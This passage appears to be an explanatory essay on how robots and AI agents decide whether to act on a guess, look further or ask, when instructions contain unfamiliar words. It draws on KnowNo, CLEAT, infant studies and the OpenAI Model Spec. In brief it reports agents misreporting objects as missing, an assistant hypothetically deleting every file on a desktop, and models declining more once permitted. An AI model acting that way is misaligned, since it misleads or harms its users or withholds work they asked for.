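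ROAM with GPT-3.5 sometimes reported that an object was missing when it was there. In 56% of the cases examined, the agent had failed to reach the right room. A robot should therefore say where it has looked. "I couldn't find a peeler in the top drawer" is more useful than "There is no peeler", because the person can tell the robot to try the next drawer.

### When the word is unfamiliar too

These benchmarks mostly use familiar words. Yeke and colleagues told the model that described their images to use common nouns a non-expert would recognize and to avoid brand names. MEBench uses invented words, but it always includes a novel object for the word to refer to. The nonsense instructions in *LIBERO-PRO* didn't name anything. Of the studies described here, only the experiments with the grey square gave listeners an invented word, a possible referent and a way to answer "none of these".

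A robot that knows what a rubber duck looks like can check every object on the counter and conclude that none is a duck. It can't check for a dax in the same way, so results for familiar words may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

A good test would therefore use the same invented words in scenes with zero, one and several unnamed objects. A robot that refuses whenever it hears a strange word would fail when there is only one unnamed object, which is very likely the dax. A robot that always brings something would fail when there are none, and often when there are several.

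The test should also sometimes put the dax in the drawer and leave a different unnamed utensil on the counter. No robot could get all of these cases right by looking at the counter, but the experimenter can check whether its confidence is justified. If the utensil on the counter is the dax in seven out of ten such scenes, the robot should be about 70% sure that it is. A robot that is always certain has ignored the possibility that the dax is in the drawer.

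## Deciding whether to act, look or ask

A robot that is 85% sure it has found the dax still has to decide whether 85% is good enough. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the person wants to stir a sauce and the robot brings the wrong utensil, it can go back for another. If she has told it to throw the dax away, a mistake may destroy something she wanted to keep.

Let *p* be the chance that the robot's best guess is right, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of asking. A robot that acts on its guess is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. A robot that asks pays *c* and makes no mistake, as long as the answer is correct. It should therefore ask when:

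(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

We can set *c* = 1 by using the burden of one question as the unit. With one unnamed utensil on the counter, *p* was 0.85, so asking is better than acting if a mistake is more than 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, times as bad as asking a question. With two unnamed gadgets, *p* falls to 0.425, and asking is better if a mistake is more than about 1.7 times as bad.

The robot may also be able to look. Suppose that if the dax is out of view, which has a 10% chance, it is in the next room, and that checking there adds a loss of 0.4. Suppose also that the robot would recognize the dax, perhaps because it is still in its labelled box. If the robot finds the dax, it brings it. Otherwise it brings the utensil, which is wrong only if "dax" is another word for the cup or the spoon, a 5% chance. The expected loss from looking is therefore 0.4 + 0.05 × *L*.

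| Cost of a mistake | Act | Look, then act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (she sends the robot back) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | Act |
| 5 (the sauce burns while she waits) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1 | Look |
| 50 (the robot throws the wrong thing away) | 7.50 | 2.90 | 1 | Ask |

With these figures, acting is best if the penalty for a mistake is below 4, looking is best between 4 and 12, and asking is best above 12. If there are two gadgets on the counter, looking next door is never the best choice, because an empty room doesn't show which gadget is the dax.

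The robot could also look first and ask only if it finds nothing. But it would find nothing 90% of the time, so the expected effort would be 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, which is more than asking straight away. Looking first would save effort only if the effort of looking were less than 0.1.

These numbers are invented, and a real robot would find *L*, the harm from a mistake, the hardest to estimate. It can more easily tell whether it could undo the action, and sometimes it can make a mistake less harmful. If it puts the utensil in a box beside the bin, the person can take it back out. If that reduces *L* from 50 to 3, acting on the guess becomes the best choice again.

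Declining also causes a loss, which is whatever the person misses out on when nothing is done. If she has gone out and can't answer, the robot can leave the utensil on the counter until she returns. The loss from waiting might be 2, compared with 2.9 for looking and 7.5 for acting.

### What looking can settle

In the kitchen example, the robot can settle everything with one question, because the person knows both what she wants and where it is. Looking can only show the robot what is there, not what she wants. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, build a robot around this difference. It can move its camera to read a label on the far side of a box, and ask when the user hasn't said which medicine they want. Sun and colleagues also drew this distinction, between uncertainty and ambiguity.

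Liu and Yang's robot is an arm with a camera near its gripper. After each view, a vision-language model decides whether to take another view, ask the user a question or select an object. They compared it with three robots that never moved the camera before choosing. One guessed from the first view, one asked about a single object at a time ("Do you mean the object on the right?"), and one asked the user to choose between objects by their appearance. They tested each robot once in each of nine scenes.

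| Scenes | Looks and asks | Guesses | Asks about one object | Asks between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a hidden or unreadable detail | 5 right | 2 right | 5 right | 5 right |
| Two where the user had to say which medicine they wanted | 2 right | 0 right | 2 right | 2 right |
| Two with the requested medicine out of view | 2 right | 0 right | 0 right | 0 right |

In the first five scenes, the robot that could look needed no questions, while the two asking robots needed one each. But the robot that could look took 16 extra views to find the volume number on one of two books with the same title. If each view were even a tenth as much trouble as a question, asking would have been less trouble.

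Questions failed when the right medicine was out of view. In one of these scenes, the user had asked for digestive tablets, and a robot with a fixed camera asked whether they wanted the white object on the left or a black one. Both were wrong, but the user chose the white one instead of objecting.

The robot that could look did better in that scene, although it also asked a question it didn't need. It said it couldn't see the tablets and asked whether the user wanted one of the two boxes in view. The user just repeated the name, and the robot kept searching until it found the right box.

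Looking can also improve a question. In another scene, the robot moved its camera close enough to read the packages, then asked which of three named medicines the user wanted. The user said they wanted something for stomach problems. A robot that hadn't read the labels could only have asked about colours and stripes, and would have had trouble using the user's answer.

Each scene had only one trial, so these results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often. Liu and Yang also left out cases in which the user and the camera disagree, such as when a user insists that the spoon is a ladle. A robot would then have to decide which to trust, and another look might not help.

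### Limiting how often the robot is wrong

The cost rule needs a good estimate of *p*, and a language model's stated confidence may be far too high. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, deal with this by checking the model's confidence against examples with known answers. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible actions. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
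2. The model gives each of the five options a confidence score.
3. The system discards every option whose score is below a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect a few hundred example scenes, label the right option in each, and record 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. A high number means that the model gave the right answer little credit. With 400 examples and a target of being wrong at most 15% of the time, they sort these numbers and take the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. (In practice they use a slightly stricter target, to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

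Suppose that number is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If it gives "bring the utensil" a confidence of 0.7 and no other option more than 0.15, it brings the utensil. If it gives each of two gadgets 0.4, it keeps both and asks.

The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. An older model, GPT-3.5, tended to be biased towards the last two options whatever they were, but it chose correct plans 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. It achieved this by asking for help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% for a better model.

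Ren and colleagues tested that better model on a real robot in an office kitchen. With KnowNo, it planned correctly in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. A simpler method that added up the model's raw confidence scores needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. Across their experiments, KnowNo reduced the amount of help needed by 10% to 24%.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

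- New requests come from the same mix of situations as the examples. If nobody used an unfamiliar word in the examples, the guarantee doesn't cover "dax".
- The description of the scene includes every relevant object. A utensil that the camera software missed would not be in it.
- The person answers correctly.
- The robot can carry out the plan. In the office kitchen, it completed the task in only 76% of trials, although its plan was right in 87%.

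The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If 5% of requests contain unfamiliar words, a robot could get all of them wrong and still reach 85% overall by getting about 89.5% of the others right. An engineer who cares about unfamiliar words should therefore measure the error rate on those requests separately.

KnowNo does allow for a missing referent, through its fifth option. If the dax is in a closed drawer and the robot has only listed things on the counter, "an option not listed here" is the right answer. What happens next depends on which options survive:

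- If the fifth option and "bring the utensil" both survive, the robot asks, and the person can tell it about the drawer.
- If only "bring the utensil" survives, the robot brings the wrong thing without asking.
- If "bring the utensil" and "bring the cup" survive, the robot asks, but both choices are wrong. Ren and colleagues assume that the person will then stop the robot. The user who wanted digestive tablets didn't.

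The robot should therefore include "or is it somewhere else?" in its question even when it considers that unlikely. Some of the example scenes should also lack the right object. Otherwise, the threshold will not reflect how much confidence the model gives the fifth option when the object is missing.

KnowNo targets an error rate, so putting the wrong utensil on the table counts the same as putting the wrong one in the bin. A user could set a stricter target for actions that are hard to undo. An agent that weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking should ask whenever its chance of error is above 2%, if the mistake is as bad as having to answer 50 questions.

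According to Liu and Yang, a system called CLARA (2024) classified commands as clear, ambiguous or infeasible before deciding what to do, and asked a question only when one was needed. Oyama and colleagues based their robot's single question on CLARA. If the robot still can't identify the object after the answer, it picks the most probable one. That is reasonable for fetching a stuffed pig, but a robot with a 50% chance of throwing away the wrong gadget should ask again.

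Training can also remove a robot's ability to ask. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first used 1,150 artificial dialogues to teach a vision-language model to hold conversations about ambiguous instructions. The model learned to signal that an instruction was ambiguous, that it was ready to act, or that it was refusing, for example because the object was absent. When the researchers then trained the same model to control a robot arm, it stopped asking questions, even when they retrained only part of it.

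Lin and colleagues solved the problem by leaving the conversational part unchanged and training only the parts that control movement. This may help explain why some robots act on any instruction, since people usually train them on demonstrations in which nobody asks anything. However, each of the 11 tasks began with an ambiguous instruction, such as "Put the fruit on the plate" when there were several fruits. A robot that always asked would have had an advantage, so the tasks don't show whether their robot could recognize when it didn't need to ask.

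### Whether the answer would help

A robot can be unsure about something that makes no difference to what it should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. If it asks which airline the user prefers, it learns something about the user but is no closer to choosing a flight. If it asks when they need to arrive, it may be able to choose. Similarly, a robot that asks whether the dax is metal learns something about daxes, but if both gadgets on the counter are metal, it still doesn't know which one to bring.

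Huang and colleagues therefore measure the value of a question by its effect on the outcome:

value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result without asking

In the kitchen example, if the robot would otherwise bring the utensil, the value of asking is 0.15 × *L* − 1, where *L* is the harm done by a mistake, measured in questions. If a mistake is as bad as asking 3 questions, the value is −0.55 and the robot should not ask. If it is as bad as asking 50, the value is 6.5 and the robot should ask.

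A software agent usually has no such formula, so CLEAT estimates the value by experiment. During training, it stops a task partway through and runs the rest several times with the same simulated user and the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it continues as normal. The difference in average results is the value of that question. A small program called a controller learns to predict these differences. When the agent is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

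The value of asking also depends on how well the agent can use the answer. Asking is a waste if the agent ignores the answer, and can make the result worse if the agent misunderstands it. One of the robots in Liu and Yang's experiment asked whether the user meant the object with the colourful pattern. The user replied with the name of the medicine, and the robot repeated its question. Questions become more valuable as an agent gets better at using answers, but the agent may also get better at managing without asking. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the controller while they train the agent.

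Using Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, including travel planning and customer service. In travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the model without extra training. One test is especially relevant because it penalizes both asking about complete instructions and going ahead with incomplete ones. The method scored 84.0% on that test, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. In two of the other settings, its lead was under one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

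The researchers also tried guiding the training by how much each answer would reveal about the user. This did worse than guidance by value in all six settings where they compared the two. In two customer-service settings, airline and telecom, it did worse than no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

Even after training, the agent found out everything it needed in only 35% of tasks where the request was missing information. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how real people would react to the questions.

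### Choosing the question

Once a robot has decided to ask, it should try to settle the matter with one question that the person can easily answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, compare the possible questions with this formula:

IG(*a*) = H(*C*) − H(*C* | *a*)

H(*C*) is the entropy of the candidate set, a measure of how uncertain the robot is about which object the person wants. H(*C* | *a*) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot learned the object's colour, size or some other attribute *a*. The information gain, IG(*a*), is H(*C*) minus H(*C* | *a*).

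Suppose there are four gadgets on the counter, each equally likely to be the one meant. They are all the same size but different colours, and two are metal and two are plastic. The robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, since picking out one gadget from four takes two yes-or-no answers. A question about colour removes both bits, one about material removes 1 bit, and one about size removes none, so the robot should ask about colour.

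Here, unlike in the flight example, information gain matches usefulness, because the robot only has to find out which object the person wants and every distinction between the candidates matters.

Several attributes may be equally informative, so Terashima and colleagues asked 1,200 people which features of an object they found easiest to remember. People generally ranked printed text and colour highest, and material and size lowest. For stuffed animals, which had no text, they ranked shape first. The system uses these rankings to break ties. For a shelf of books, it asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

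In a test with pictures of 120 scenes, a vision-language model identified the right object after one answer 88.5% of the time with the system's questions, 79.4% when the model wrote its own questions freely, and 73.7% when it chose one attribute to ask about. People also found the system's questions easiest to answer. Some of the improvement may come from listing the choices. When the model chose to ask about the colour of the books, it asked only, "Which color book would you like?", without listing the colours.

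Terashima and colleagues tested under favourable conditions. They used only scenes in which a single attribute could identify the object, and they left out objects the model had failed to detect. The people answering could also see the scene, whereas someone calling from another room would have to remember what the dax looked like.

Questions about appearance suit unfamiliar words, because the robot can ask "Is the dax the red one or the white one?" without knowing what a dax is. But in asking this, the robot assumes that the dax is on the counter. Its questions about the medicine boxes relied on a similar assumption, and so does the information-gain formula, which includes only the objects that the robot has detected.

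If there is only one unnamed utensil, the robot could hold it up and ask, "Is this the dax?" The answer has an 85% chance of being yes. If it is no, there is a two-thirds chance that the dax is out of view (0.10 / 0.15), in which case the robot needs a second question to find out where it is. Asking "Is this the dax, or is it somewhere else?" prompts the person to give the location straight away. Rubavicius and colleagues found with apples that a small change in wording can get the robot much more information.

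### When children ask for help

Children ask for help before they can put a question into words. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested whether 20-month-olds do this when unsure. The experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view, so the infant could only guess where the toy was. The researchers taught 40 infants that they could turn to their parent for help. Another 40 were not taught this, and their parents did not respond to them.

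The infants who could ask were right on 66% of the trials on which they pointed, compared with 56% for the others. Over all trials, the two groups gave about the same proportion of correct answers, but those who could ask made fewer mistakes. They mostly asked when they would otherwise have been wrong, in line with the cost rule. They also asked more often when they hadn't seen the toy hidden, and more often after long delays than short ones.

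However, 14 of the 40 trained infants never asked, and these 14 did no better than the untrained group. Two others asked on every trial. Untrained infants sometimes turned to their parents too, but no more often on the hard trials than on the easy ones. So infants of this age can notice that they are unsure, but many need to learn that asking is an option. Language models similarly declined more often once a prompt told them they could.

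The infants had to remember a location, which is different from working out a word. But in a study of new words by Bleijlevens and colleagues, two- and three-year-olds also looked to their parents more often when the cartoon bear's history gave them no clue. Younger children may also seek help selectively. According to its full title, *I don't know but I know who to ask* (2020) is about 12-month-olds who seek information from knowledgeable adults.

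Requests for help make up a small part of what toddlers communicate at home. Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026), in *Growing Communicators*, analysed an hour of video from each of 47 children aged 13, 18 or 23 months. The children started 2,817 exchanges by pointing, reaching, giving or holding something out. They were sharing an interest or a feeling in half of these exchanges, wanted an object or an action in 40%, and were seeking information or help in 8.3%, or about five times an hour per child.

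The researchers found no significant difference between the age groups, but their sample was too small to detect anything but a large one. They also counted unclear cases as sharing and left out questions without a gesture, so the true figure may be higher. The study doesn't show how often the toddlers were unsure and kept quiet. Asking was easy for them, since their parents responded to 98% of the exchanges they started.

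*Why Is Theory of Mind Important for Referential Communication?* (Sidera, Perpiñà and colleagues, 2016) reviews research showing that schoolchildren tend to overestimate how well they have understood an ambiguous message, so they often don't realize that they need to ask. Children become nearly as good as adults at listening only when they are eight or nine. Skill at reading other people may not prevent this overconfidence. In one experiment with adults, people who were good at judging others' expressions sometimes did worse at building a model from spoken instructions. The researchers suggested that they may have been too sure of what the speaker meant, or felt uncomfortable asking. A robot that reasons well about speakers could become overconfident in the same way.

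Sidera and colleagues also report that children learn more from a clarification request when it is specific and explains what the listener didn't understand. An example is "I don't know the word 'dax'. Is it the red one?", as opposed to just "What?"

### The case against asking

Each question takes the person's time and attention, and even good systems can ask many questions. In an experiment in which a robot arm sorted toy food, KnowNo needed help at some point in 92% of trials. Suppose the kitchen robot gets 20 requests a day like the one for the dax, and a mistake is as bad for the person as three questions. Asking every time would mean 20 questions, while guessing every time would be only as bad as nine, so the person would be better off with a robot that guessed and was sometimes wrong.

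If the person is on the phone, the harm from an interruption might be 4 instead of 1, and asking would then be better than guessing only if the harm from a mistake were more than about 27. Asking also causes delay, and a software agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer. It can reduce the delay by first finishing everything that doesn't depend on the answer.

The person being asked may not know the answer. If a man asks for the dax because his mother wants it, he may not know what it is either. Asking can also fail because the person or the model makes an error. In Terashima and colleagues' test, such errors led the model to pick the wrong object 11.5% of the time even after the best kind of question. If a question left the kitchen robot wrong that often, the expected loss from asking would be 1 + 0.115 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from a mistake. Asking would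 then be better than guessing only if *L* were more than about 29, and it would never be better than looking in the next room.

These are good reasons to avoid unnecessary questions, but a robot can state its guess while it acts instead of guessing silently: "I'm bringing the metal one, assuming that's the dax." Suppose the demand on the person's attention counts as a loss of 0.1, and she catches four out of five mistakes before they do any harm. Ignoring the small effort of correcting the robot, the expected loss is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.15 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from an uncaught mistake. This is 0.19 when *L* is 3 and 0.25 when *L* is 5, which is better than acting silently, looking or asking. Asking becomes better only when *L* is more than 30.

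The advantage of stating a guess before acting on it depends on whether the listener notices mistakes and has time to object. If she catches only one mistake in five, and a mistake counts as a loss of 3, stating the guess has an expected loss of 0.46, about the same as saying nothing. A robot carrying a utensil across the kitchen gives her several seconds to object, but a software agent may delete a file before she has read the message.

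When the robot needs an answer, one specific question is usually less of a burden than a general one followed by several more. The answer can also apply to later requests. If the penalty for a mistake is 3, each guess has an expected penalty of 0.45. A robot that never learns whether it was right will repeat a wrong guess, so three requests for the dax have a total expected penalty of 1.35. Asking once has a penalty of 1 and settles all three. A robot should therefore be more willing to ask about a word it expects to hear again.

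### What developers tell their models

Companies that build language models also have to decide how much a model should assume. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In early 2025, its guidelines included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This guideline combines the two replies to the case against asking.

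The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Every word in the request is familiar, but the assistant misunderstands what the user wants. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant is told to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. Sorting the files into folders would be fairly safe under several readings of the request, while deleting them is safe only if one particular reading is right.

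OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model working as an agent should fill in the missing details of incomplete instructions itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions. The model has to balance finishing the task quickly and well against several other considerations, including whether it can reverse an action and whether the result would be an unpleasant surprise. This is close to the cost rule, with reversibility as a rough guide to *L*, but OpenAI does not say how likely or how serious a mistake must be before the model should ask.

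OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection describes how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. An agent that follows this advice would search its past messages for an unfamiliar word like "dax" before asking what it means.

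In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Requests with unfamiliar words are often difficult because both guessing and asking can be reasonable.

The Model Spec also describes a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't always meet. For example, GPT-5.4 never asked or declined when Yeke and colleagues gave it ambiguous instructions, although their prompt encouraged it to act.

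The advice to prefer reversible actions is fairly practical for the agent told to "run the file through dax". If the third tool might be "dax" and only changes files on the user's machine, the agent can run it on a copy and tell the user that it assumed this was the tool they meant. If the tool might send the file to someone outside the company, the agent should ask first, because sending a copy would still expose the file's contents.
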